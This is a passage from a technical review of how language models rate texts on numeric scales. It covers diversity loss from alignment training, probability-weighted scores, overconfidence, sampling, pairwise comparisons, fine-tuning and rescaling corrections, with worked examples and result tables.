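The training data also affect how much variety each stage of training removes. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of the open model Olmo 3 through training and measured how much their answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The version that learned to reason from the outputs of two other models lost 62 percent of the base model's variety in instruction tuning and another 4 percent in preference tuning. The version with more varied training data lost 38 percent in the first stage and another 23 percent in the second.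 Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety.

### Does alignment training create preferences or reveal them?

Alignment training may amplify preferences that the base model already has. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found that Llama 3.1's base models produced 7 slightly more often than any other random number, and that the assistant versions produced it far more often than the base models did. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which annotators tended to favor answers to which base models assigned higher probability, even when the alternatives were equally correct. Preference tuning on such choices could contribute to the amplification by making typical answers even more likely.

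Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this idea with metaphors. They trained Llama 3.1's base model on about a thousand example answers, including 30 metaphors on other topics. When asked for a metaphor about time, the trained model often called it a river, although none of the examples did. The model did not learn to compare time to a sandwich from one added example, but it did learn such an implausible comparison from five to seven copies. Even without this training, the base model compared time to a river in 87 percent of its metaphors about time when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help."

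If the same is true of ratings, a base model might also cluster its scores on a few numbers when the prompt makes it respond like an assistant. Sato and colleagues' comparison can't rule that out, because it used the same plain prompt for both versions of each model.

Ansari's results fit amplification less well. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B had no preference for 17 when asked for a random number from 1 to 30, but the assistant version chose it almost every time. In Qwen3 1.7B, the favorite changed from 17 to 15. Alignment training made the distribution of choices less even in all 15 pairs of models, but the base model's favorite often didn't predict the assistant's.

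Findings about written answers may not apply to ratings. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that alignment training made models' own writing more predictable but hardly changed how much they favored predictable writing when judging. However, *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that alignment training concentrates probability most sharply near the start of an answer, which may still affect one-digit ratings because they are so short.

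Alignment training may contribute to sensitivity to prompt wording as well as to token bias. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrased questions than the base version was.

### Training models to spread their answers

More training can also make a model's answers more varied. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, trained three assistant models to match a target distribution $p^*$ by minimizing

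$$L = -\sum_y p^*(y) \log p_\theta(y)$$

where $p_\theta(y)$ is the model's probability of answer $y$. For random numbers from 1 to 10, the target gave each number a probability of 0.1. They measured the result by entropy, which is 0 if a model always gives the same answer and 2.30 if it gives all ten numbers equally often.

| Model | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 1.16 | 2.28 |
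| Llama 2 13B | 1.07 | 2.29 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.88 | 2.30 |

Without this training, the models would have needed a temperature above 10 to give equally varied answers. When Zhang and colleagues trained the models on five kinds of random choice, such as names, fruits and dates, the models' answers also became more varied on a sixth kind that wasn't in the training.

The concentrated distribution in these models can therefore change, but an even spread is the wrong target for a rater. If a model gave every score the same probability for every text, its ratings would contain no information about the texts.

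## Overconfidence in the most likely score, and what averaging recovers

A model that strongly favors one number still gives small probabilities to others, and those probabilities can contain information about the text. The probability-weighted score keeps some of this information, but less when the model puts nearly all the probability on one number.

### The formula and its first uses

Let $S$ be the set of valid scores, such as the whole numbers from 1 to 9, and let $P(s)$ be the probability that the model gives to score $s$. Licht and colleagues calculate the probability-weighted score as

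$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{p_S}\sum_{s \in S} s\,P(s), \qquad p_S = \sum_{s \in S} P(s)$$

The division by $p_S$, the total probability of all valid scores, is necessary because models also give some probability to tokens that aren't scores. Suppose a model gives "6" a probability of 0.5, "7" a probability of 0.4 and the word "The" the remaining 0.1. Without the division, the sum is 5.8, which is lower than both scores. Dividing by 0.9 gives 6.44.

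Some vocabularies contain several tokens for the same answer, such as one with a leading space and one without. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), which studies yes-or-no verdicts, adds up the probabilities of all tokens that express the same verdict before dividing by the total. The same step works for numeric ratings.

Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, used the weighted score, without the division, to rate summaries and chatbot replies. They had noticed that one digit usually dominated the ratings, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and that models returned whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals. On the SummEval summaries, weighting raised the average rank correlation with human ratings from 0.346 to 0.401 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.502 to 0.514 for GPT-4. OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for GPT-4 at the time, so Liu and colleagues estimated them from 20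 sampled answers per summary. The smaller gain could be due to either the model or this rougher estimate.

Weighting lowered GPT-4's score on Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, from 0.446 to 0.418. Liu and colleagues consider this comparison unfair because the many ties among whole-number ratings inflate the unweighted figure.

Researchers still use the method. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), for example, applies it to essay ratings from 0 to 9 by GPT-4.1 and two open models.

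### The average compared with the most likely score

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether the weighted score (the mean) or the most likely score (the mode) agrees better with human preferences. Four models rated chatbot replies from 1 to 9. A method earned one point if it gave the higher score to the reply that people preferred, and half a point for a tie. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. Some of these used prompts that showed two replies at once. In the 40 comparisons where the model rated each reply separately, the mean was more accurate in 33, based on the published accuracies.

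The table shows the accuracy of pointwise ratings on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 pairs of replies. Each model rated the replies both with and without first writing a short explanation.

| Model | Explanation first: mode | Explanation first: mean | Score only: mode | Score only: mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
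| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement from averaging comes from breaking ties. When the models gave only a score, the two replies had the same most likely score in 17 percent of pairs for GPT-4o and 35 percent for Llama. In those pairs, the mean favored the right reply 72 percent of the time for GPT-4o and 69 percent for Llama. In the remaining pairs, the mean and the most likely score were almost equally accurate.

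Most of the benefit of averaging comes from the fractional part of the mean. Rounding GPT-4o's means to whole numbers reduced its accuracy from 88.0 to 85.2 percent, only slightly above the 84.0 percent from using the most likely score (the mode).

A finer scale didn't reduce ties. On a scale from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 20 percent of pairs, slightly more often than on the nine-point scale. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the uneven spread of probabilities on this scale to token bias. In one test, GPT-4o gave multiples of 5 an average probability of 0.036, but gave the numbers directly next to them only 0.002 each.

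Newer models give similar results. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on five scales, and the mean ranked texts better than the mode in most usable runs.

*TrustJudge* (2025) explains the advantage by pointing out that very different probability distributions can have the same mode. The same is true of the mean, though to a lesser extent. A model that puts all its probability on 6 and a model that splits it evenly between 5 and 7 both have a mean of 6. *JudgeMoE* measured how much the detail lost in the mean helps by training a program to predict human scores from the six models' outputs. The rank correlation was 0.263 when the program used only the modes, 0.310 with only the means, 0.367 with both and 0.378 with further summaries of the probabilities. The last increase was small enough to be due to chance.

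Scores that rank replies better are not necessarily closer to human ratings. Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate 1,000 replies from HelpSteer2 on the collection's scale from 0 to 4, and averaging did little to bring its helpfulness ratings closer to the human ones. The mode differed from individual human ratings by 0.87 points on average, and the mean by 0.88. A measure that penalizes large errors more heavily improved slightly, from 1.24 for the mode to 1.19 for the mean.

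### How confidence limits the average

Suppose two models rate the same two texts, and 6 is the most likely score for both texts under both models. One model spreads its probability over 6 and the neighboring scores, while the other puts nearly all of it on 6.

| Model | Text | P(5) | P(6) | P(7) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse | First | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 6.05 |
| Diffuse | Second | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.70 |
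| Confident | First | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 6.00 |
| Confident | Second | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 5.98 |

The second text's mean score is lower by 0.35 points under the diffuse model, but by only 0.02 under the confident one. If the probabilities are exact, a difference of 0.02 is still enough to put the texts in the right order, but it is far too small to show how much they differ. A histogram of the confident model's means would look almost the same as a histogram of its modes.

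Averaging over the score probabilities can produce high rank agreement even when the ratings remain clustered around a few numbers. On a scale from 1 to 9, a model that gives "8" a probability of 0.98 has a mean of at least 7.86, even if all the remaining probability is on "1".

Licht and colleagues compared how Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B rated survey answers for fear of immigration. The two models' most likely scores were concentrated on 6 to a similar degree, but the larger model was much more confident, so averaging smoothed its ratings less.

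Licht and colleagues also attribute Llama 70B's errors on the campaign ads to extreme confidence. Those errors were more than twice as large as Qwen 2.5 72B's, even though the two models ranked the ads about equally well. Averaging left the clusters in Llama's scores virtually unchanged. Even with five worked examples in the prompt, its weighted scores were concentrated around 0, 0.9 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

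Confidence explains the lost detail well, but it only partly explains the size of the errors, which also depends on where the heaps are. A confident model whose heaps were close to the reference scores could still have a small RMSE. The two models also differ in many ways besides confidence, so comparing them can't isolate its effect.

### Whether confidence causes heaping

Confidence can't by itself explain why the most likely scores heap on certain numbers. Raising the temperature makes a model less confident about every text without changing any text's most likely score. In practice, Llama 8B's most likely scores heaped on 6 even though it was less confident in them.

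Confidence matters more if the researcher samples answers or averages the probabilities. In the example above, the diffuse model would answer 6 for the first text 45 percent of the time, and the confident model 98 percent. Overconfidence therefore makes sampled ratings heap more, and it prevents averaging from smoothing out heaps that have another cause.

A researcher could soften the probabilities by raising the temperature before averaging. At a temperature of 3, the confident model's means would be 6.00 and 5.94, so the difference would grow from 0.02 to 0.06. But a higher temperature also pulls all means toward the middle of the scale, and neither it nor ordinary averaging removes a preference for certain numbers. The uncorrected ratings in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* were already probability-weighted, and subtracting the models' number preferences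 still reduced the ratings' errors.

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) reports that two Qwen3 models gave most solutions to research-level mathematics problems a score near 10 on a scale from 1 to 10, while OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models used much more of the scale. The paper describes the Qwen ratings as overconfident. The scores near 10 show that the Qwen models scored generously, but a model can do that and still be uncertain about each solution. Even high confidence can be justified, so showing overconfidence would require the probability behind each score and a record of how often that score was right.

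### Why preference tuning may make models too sure

Licht and colleagues cite Tian and colleagues (2023) and Xie and colleagues (2024) for the claim that language models' confidence is often poorly calibrated and concentrated on the most likely answer. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) offers an explanation based on direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference tuning. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, a preferred one $y_w$ and a less preferred one $y_l$. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) gives the quantity that training increases for each pair as

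$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the difference into a probability that the first answer is preferred. The formula rewards the model for predicting which answer people prefer, whether or not the model's probability for an answer matches how often that answer is right.

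If the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers and people always prefer the first, training can make the tuned model very lopsided. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, even when the tuned model gives the first answer 1,000 times as often as the second, the predicted probability that people prefer the first is only 67 percent. Training therefore continues to increase this ratio, which would have to exceed three billion for the predicted probability to reach 90 percent.

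This shows why DPO can produce extreme probabilities, but its effect on a one-digit rating may differ, because preference data typically consist of whole chatbot replies. A direct test would measure models' confidence in their ratings before and after preference tuning and check it against human scores. Sato and colleagues' comparison of base and assistant models doesn't settle this, because it used averages of sampled answers rather than token probabilities.

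### Writing an explanation before the score

Prompts often ask the model to explain its judgment before scoring, which makes the final score look more certain. In Wang and colleagues' tests on RewardBench, GPT-4o's probability distribution over the nine scores had an average standard deviation of 0.82 points when the model gave only a score and 0.31 points when it explained itself first. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average fell from 0.81 to 0.48 points.

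When a model writes an explanation before its score, the token probabilities for the score reflect only the uncertainty that remains after that explanation. They leave out the variation between the explanations the model could have written. Suppose half of a model's possible explanations lead it to give a 5 with certainty, and the other half lead it to give a 7 with certainty. The token probabilities in each run then show no uncertainty, although the model's average score over many runs is 6.

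Omitting the explanation raised RewardBench accuracy, averaged over the four models, by 6.5 percentage points with the mean but only 1.4 points with the mode. Most of the benefit came from the three small models. GPT-4o's accuracy with the mean rose by 0.6 points on RewardBench and fell by 0.4 points on MT-Bench, the other collection. Wang and colleagues tried only one prompt wording for explanations and always used the model's most likely explanation, so they didn't test whether averaging over several explanations would have restored the lost information.

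*G-EVAL* avoided this problem even though its prompt included reasoning. The model wrote evaluation steps once for each task, and the prompt for every text then included those same steps and asked only for scores.

### When token probabilities are unavailable

Researchers can read every token's probability in an open model they run themselves, but commercial interfaces return few of these probabilities or none. When Licht and colleagues tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's interface returned only the 20 most likely tokens. With five worked examples in the prompt, those 20 tokens typically lacked at least one of the nine scores for more than 90 percent of the texts. *Auditing the Judge* mentions the same 20-token limit for a commercial interface in 2026.

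That figure overstates the problem for the weighted score. If the 20 listed tokens have a total probability of 0.999, the missing scores have at most 0.001 between them, and including them would move the mean by no more than 0.008 points on a scale from 1 to 9. The 20-token limit is a bigger obstacle for methods that correct each score's probability separately, because they need a value even for unlikely scores.

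It also matters more on long scales. When GPT-4o rated replies from 1 to 99 without an explanation, the scores among the top 20 tokens had an average total probability of only 0.88 to 0.90. When it explained its rating first, the total was above 0.99 because the probabilities were more concentrated.

### Repeated sampling as a substitute

If an interface returns no probabilities, a researcher can ask for the same rating many times and average the answers. As the number of answers grows, this average approaches the weighted score if the temperature is 1, but a lower temperature concentrates the answers on the most likely scores and can shift the average. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) used about 100 answers per text.

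Detecting small differences takes far more samples from a confident model. For the two texts in the example above, reducing the typical sampling error to half the true difference would take about 31 answers per text from the diffuse model and about 600 from the confident one. With 20 answers per text, the confident model has a 30 percent chance of answering 6 every time for both texts.

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured how much sampling helps recent commercial models. For each of about 1,750 requests in RewardBench 2, a model rated four replies separately on a scale from 1 to 10, writing a short explanation before each score. The model counted as correct only if the best reply had the highest average score, with no tie. The table gives costs relative to rating each reply once with GPT-5.4.

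| Model | Accuracy with one answer | Accuracy with eight answers | Cost of eight answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 82.7% | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 71.4% | 0.4 |

Eight answers cost about five times as much as one because the interface charged for the prompt once. Three answers provided about 70 percent of the gain. Sampling helped even at a temperature of 0 because GPT-5.4's answers still varied between runs. Its accuracy at that setting rose from 72.5 to 77.1 percent.

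GPT-5.4's share of ties fell from 20.4 to 4.5 percent, which was especially valuable under the strict scoring rule. If every tie had been between the best reply and one other, and had been decided by a coin toss, accuracy would have been about 82 percent with one answer and 84 percent with eight. Much of the gain therefore came from breaking ties, as it did with token probabilities. Lail and Markham turned off the models' built-in reasoning, so the benefit could be smaller for models that reason at length first.

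Repeated answers share the model's systematic errors, which limits what sampling can achieve. If a model's ratings have a systematic error of size $b$ and vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the RMSE of an average of $k$ answers is

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}}$$

If a model's ratings have a systematic error of 1 point and a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging eight answers reduces the RMSE only from 1.12 points to 1.02, and averaging more cannot bring it below 1.

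*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found that averaging several runs of GPT-5 only modestly improved its agreement with the average human rating. One set of the model's ratings agreed with that average about as well as the combined ratings of two people did, and adding more people improved the human panel's agreement substantially. Using several models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In *JudgeMoE*, the errors of the six models had an average pairwise correlation of 0.78.

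## Trials of other methods: comparisons in pairs, examples, fine-tuning and rescaling

Averaging breaks ties between ratings but doesn't remove a model's systematic errors. Researchers have also tried having the model compare two texts, adding scored examples to the prompt, training a smaller model on human judgments, using some human scores to correct the ratings afterwards, and collecting answers in words instead of numbers.

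### Comparisons in pairs

In a pairwise prompt, the model reads two texts and answers "1" or "2" for the one with more of the quality. A preference for 8 on a rating scale can't affect this answer, but a preference for the first text or for the label "1" can. Licht and colleagues therefore presented each pair four times, with every combination of order and label. They illustrate the method with this pair:

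| Position of item 1 | Label of item 1 | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Preference for item 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Text 1 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| First | Text 2 | 0.699 | 0.301 | 0.301 |
| Second | Text 2 | 0.197 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| Second | Text 1 | 0.651 | 0.349 | 0.651 |

The four preferences for item 1 average 0.688, which leaves 0.312 for item 2, so item 1 wins. The first prompt alone would have made item 1 a near-certain winner, and the second alone would have made item 2 the winner. Each item appears in each position and with each label equally often, so a preference for a position or a label helps both items equally.

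The cancellation is exact only if the preference adds a fixed amount to the probability. Suppose a model would choose item 1 with a probability of 0.7, but a label shifts the log-odds up or down by 2. The two probabilities are then 0.945 and 0.240, which average 0.59. Item 1 is still preferred, but by a smaller margin.

Rating $n$ texts takes $n$ calls to the model, while comparing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$. The 935 campaign ads form 436,645 pairs, which would take about 1.7 million calls with four versions of each pair. Comparing each text with only a few others makes the number of calls grow in proportion to $n$ rather than $n^2$. The 9,489 pairs of ads that people compared would take about 38,000 calls, still 41 times as many as rating each ad once. When Licht and colleagues doubled the number of pairs for the survey answers about immigration, the results barely changed, so a sample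 of pairs may be enough.

They found that comparisons gave better measurements than unweighted ratings but usually no better than probability-weighted ones. The table shows the zero-shot results for two models, with the comparisons converted to Bradley-Terry scores.

| Model and method | Fear: Spearman | Fear: RMSE | Ads: Spearman | Ads: RMSE | Grandstanding: Spearman | Grandstanding: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
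| Qwen 2.5 32B, weighted ratings | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, comparisons | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, weighted ratings | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, comparisons | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Weighted ratings ranked the texts slightly better than comparisons in pairs did in all six cases, whereas studies of human raters usually find comparisons more reliable than direct ratings. But the comparisons greatly reduced Llama's distance errors, which is what a user with heavily heaped ratings would want. Part of this reduction may come from the units, because the scores from the comparisons and the reference scores are both Bradley-Terry scores.

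GPT-5 also distinguished texts better in comparisons than in unweighted ratings. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), it rated chatbot replies from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Across 7,000 pairs of replies to the same request, it gave both replies the same rating in 59.8 percent of pairs, but declared a tie in only 3.9 percent when it compared them directly. With ties counted as half right, agreement with the reference scores was 60.5 percent for ratings and 80.6 percent for direct comparisons.

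In 3,662 of these pairs, GPT-5 gave both replies the same rating although the reference favored one. When it compared the two directly, it picked the favored reply in 78.5 percent of these pairs. GPT-5 could therefore often tell the replies apart even when it rated them equally. The 7,000 pairs include 500 very easy ones, which raise the overall figures, and Landesberg notes that comparisons didn't always help in stricter tests with four replies per request.

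A model that must choose a winner will do so even when two texts are equally good. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini often reversed such choices on repeated runs, including for pairs whose ratings barely differed. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence that two texts differ in quality. With many comparisons per text, the Bradley-Terry model can place evenly matched texts close together.

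### Examples in the prompt

Licht and colleagues also added five randomly chosen texts, with their scores, to the rating prompt. The next table shows each figure without and then with these examples, again for probability-weighted scores.

| Model | Fear: Spearman | Fear: RMSE | Ads: Spearman | Ads: RMSE | Grandstanding: Spearman | Grandstanding: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.40 → 0.26 | 0.85 → 0.87 | 0.19 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.57 | 0.22 → 0.24 |
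| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.71 → 0.85 | 0.26 → 0.22 | 0.87 → 0.90 | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.58 → 0.61 | 0.31 → 0.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.81 → 0.87 | 0.23 → 0.20 | 0.91 → 0.92 | 0.13 → 0.17 | 0.60 → 0.66 | 0.21 → 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 → 0.78 | 0.18 → 0.27 | 0.82 → 0.90 | 0.24 → 0.20 | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.16 → 0.39 |

The examples improved the rank correlation in 11 of the 12 cases but increased the distance error in seven. The clearest case is Llama 3.1 8B on grandstanding, where the rank correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.61 but the RMSE more than doubled, from 0.16 to 0.39. A researcher who checked only the rank correlation would have missed the increase in error.

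The examples could have shifted all of Llama's ratings up or down, or pushed them toward the ends of the scale, without changing their order. Licht and colleagues don't identify the cause, but they report that a model's confidence in its most likely score varies strongly with the prompting method, and this confidence determines how much averaging smooths the ratings. Choosing examples to illustrate particular points on the scale didn't consistently work better than choosing them at random.

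### Fine-tuning a small model

With enough human judgments, a researcher can train a model to produce a score directly. Licht and colleagues replaced the model's usual output, a probability for every token, with a single number, $r(x)$. For a pair in which people chose text $x_h$ over text $x_l$, training minimizes the loss

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(r(x_h) - r(x_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$, as in the DPO formula, turns the difference into a probability that people prefer $x_h$. This is the same loss that developers use to train reward models, which predict human preferences during preference tuning. If the model scores the chosen text one unit higher, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores that text one unit lower, the loss is 1.31. After training, the model scores each text on its own, so it needs only $n$ calls for $n$ texts. Its output is a continuous number and not a token, so it has no favorite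 digits.

DeBERTa-v3-large produced most of the best results, though it has less than a hundredth of the parameters of the largest prompted models. Each figure in the last row of the table is the best result from any combination of prompted model and rating prompt.

| Human-labeled training pairs | Fear: Spearman | Fear: RMSE | Ads: Spearman | Ads: RMSE | Grandstanding: Spearman | Grandstanding: RMSE |
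|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| All (2,729 to 32,308) | 0.91 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Best prompted ratings | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.16 |

DeBERTa ranked the grandstanding statements better than any prompted model after training on 500 pairs, and the survey answers better after 2,000. It never quite matched the best prompted model on the ads. Its distance errors were no smaller than those of the best prompted model on any collection, although a researcher without human scores couldn't know in advance which prompted model would have the smallest errors.

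More pairs didn't help every model. Llama 3.1 8B reached a rank correlation of 0.86 on fear with 500 pairs and 0.82 with 2,000.

The test also favors fine-tuning somewhat, because the training pairs and the reference scores come from the same pool of workers. A fine-tuned model can learn to repeat the mistakes those workers share, which raises its measured agreement with the reference scores.

Licht and colleagues also trained DeBERTa to predict the Bradley-Terry scores themselves instead of the winners of pairs. This needed more data, and the RMSE didn't fall steadily as they added more. One possible reason is that the training treats every Bradley-Terry score as exact, even though the score of a text with only a few comparisons is very uncertain.

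### Correcting ratings with human scores

Rescaling leaves the model and the prompt unchanged. A researcher collects human scores for a sample of texts, works out how the model's ratings relate to those scores, and uses that relationship to correct the remaining ratings. The simplest correction is a constant offset. If the model's ratings are one point too high on average, the researcher subtracts one point from each.

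A monotone map can correct each rating by a different amount, as long as a higher rating never gets a lower corrected score. Isotonic regression finds the monotone map with the smallest squared error. Distribution matching, also called quantile matching, ignores which human score belongs to which text and aligns the two distributions instead:

$$g(r) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_M(r)\big)$$

Here $F_M(r)$ is the share of the model's ratings at or below $r$, and $F_H^{-1}$ gives the human score with the same share of human scores at or below it.

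Suppose a model gives three texts a 5, three a 6 and three a 7. People give the first three texts 3, 3 and 5, the next three 3, 5 and 7, and the last three 5, 7 and 7.

| Correction | 5 becomes | 6 becomes | 7 becomes | RMSE | Average absolute error | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 6 | 7 | 1.60 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Constant offset | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1.25 | 1.11 | 0.67 |
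| Isotonic regression | 3.7 | 5 | 6.3 | 1.22 | 1.04 | 0.44 |
| Distribution matching | 3 | 5 | 7 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

Distribution matching reproduces the human distribution exactly, but isotonic regression has the smallest RMSE because its predictions stay closer to the average. The best correction therefore depends on whether a study needs accurate individual scores or a realistic distribution, and on how it measures error.

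Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, who work at the freelance marketplace Upwork, compared 17 corrections in *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026), using five collections of texts with five-point scales. They adapted the method that performed best, a version of quantile matching that updates after every new human score. GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models produced the ratings. The table gives median results for three of the corrections, with the change from the uncorrected ratings in brackets.

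| Correction | Average absolute error | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile matching | 0.53 (−31%) | 0.26 (−28%) |
| Linear regression | 0.55 (−28%) | 0.36 (−1%) |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 (−26%) | 0.40 (+9%) |

All three corrections reduced the errors by similar amounts, but only quantile matching clearly improved the distribution. Isotonic regression made it slightly worse, presumably by compressing the scores. Its larger absolute error is less surprising given that it minimizes squared errors. The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.49 both before and after correction.

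Rescaling also reduced the advantage of larger models. Averaged over all the corrections, the gap in absolute error between GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5 shrank from about 0.14 points to 0.02. Much of the smaller model's disadvantage on this measure therefore came from how it used the scale.

No correction worked well on BiGGen Bench, where every task has its own rubric. A single map can't correct the scores on every task, because a 4 can be too generous on one task and too strict on another.

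### How many human scores a correction needs

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska studied this question for constant offsets in student essay scores in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026). Five open models gave zero-shot scores to essays from three collections. For each combination of model, prompt and quality, the researchers added human-scored essays five at a time until a 95 percent confidence interval for the average error excluded zero.

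| Collection | Median number of essays | 90th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (overall quality) | 10 | 176 | 1,460 |
| ELLIPSE (six separate qualities) | 5 | 5 | 85 |
| DREsS (three separate qualities) | 5 | 176 | 650 |

In two of the 60 combinations for DREsS, even the whole collection wasn't enough to reveal a consistent error. The combinations that needed the most essays are not a serious problem for users, because their errors were very small. For example, Llama 3.1 70B with a detailed rubric on ASAP 2.0 needed 1,460 essays, but its scores were only 0.05 points too low on average.

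Detecting an error takes fewer essays than measuring its size. If a model underrates all five essays in a sample, the interval for the error will exclude zero, but the size of the error will still be uncertain. With a standard deviation of 0.7 points between essays, an offset estimated from five essays has a standard error of 0.31 points, compared with 0.10 for 50 essays. Checking again after every five essays increases the risk of a false alarm.

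Kucia and colleagues recommend correcting offsets before considering fine-tuning. How much this helps depends on how much of the error is a constant offset. With a short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's grammar scores on ELLIPSE were 1.04 points too low on average, and the average absolute error was 1.06, so nearly all of the error was a constant offset. For content on DREsS, its scores were only 0.18 points too high on average, but the average absolute error was 0.73, so correcting the offset would achieve little.

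A researcher who rewords the prompt also has to estimate the offset again. When the prompt included the full rubric, the same model's average error for cohesion on ELLIPSE went from −0.12 to −0.55 points.

More flexible corrections need more data, though not always much more. Subasic and colleagues found that results were typically about 9 percent worse than the best point in the same run if they stopped after 100 human scores, and 5 to 6 percent worse if they stopped after 200. For corrections fitted all at once, using all the available human scores instead of a tenth of them reduced the average error by only 4.3 percent.

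Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared a straight-line correction with a flexible neural network. With 100 reference scores, the two had similar errors on individual ratings, but the straight line matched the reference distribution better. With 1,500, the network had the smaller average error (0.32 points against 0.36). However, Morandi used GPT-4's scores as the reference and simulated the distorted ratings with a curve that no straight line could fit. The network's advantage with more data was therefore expected, and 1,500 scores is not a general threshold for when a network becomes more accurate.

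### Texts with the same rating

A correction based only on the rating can't separate texts that received the same number. In the example with nine texts, people gave the three texts rated 6 a 3, a 5 and a 7, but every correction gives all three a 5. When DeepSeek-V3 gave 93 percent of conference papers an 8, no such correction could have recovered any differences among those papers. Isotonic regression can also create new ties. If people scored the texts rated 7 lower on average than the texts rated 6, the method gives both groups the same corrected score.

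Probability-weighted scores provide some of the additional information needed to separate tied texts, and a researcher can rescale these scores like any other ratings. Subasic and colleagues tried a version of quantile matching that used the model's whole distribution of possible ratings. The earth mover's distance fell slightly further, from 0.26 to 0.24, while the average absolute error stayed at 0.53.

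The additional information can also come from the text. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes a correction that combines the rating with the length of the reply, because models often rate long replies higher regardless of quality. Two replies with the same rating but different lengths can then receive different corrected scores, which improved the ranking. The correction helps only as far as length explains the model's errors, so it can't recover other differences between tied replies.

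### Answers in words instead of numbers

Semantic similarity rating avoids asking for a number at all. The model answers in its own words, and a second program, an embedding model, turns the answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for one reference statement per point on the scale, such as a sentence saying that a purchase is very likely. If $\gamma_r$ is the similarity between the answer and the statement for point $r$, the probability of that point is, in the simplest version,

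$$p(r) = \frac{\gamma_r - \gamma_{\min}}{\sum_k (\gamma_k - \gamma_{\min})}$$

Suppose the similarities for points 1 to 5 are 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.58. Subtracting the lowest from each and dividing the results by their sum gives probabilities of 0, 0.08, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.32, and an average score of 3.96. Without the subtraction, all five probabilities would be close to 0.2, because embedding models produce quite similar embeddings even for opposite statements about the same purchase.

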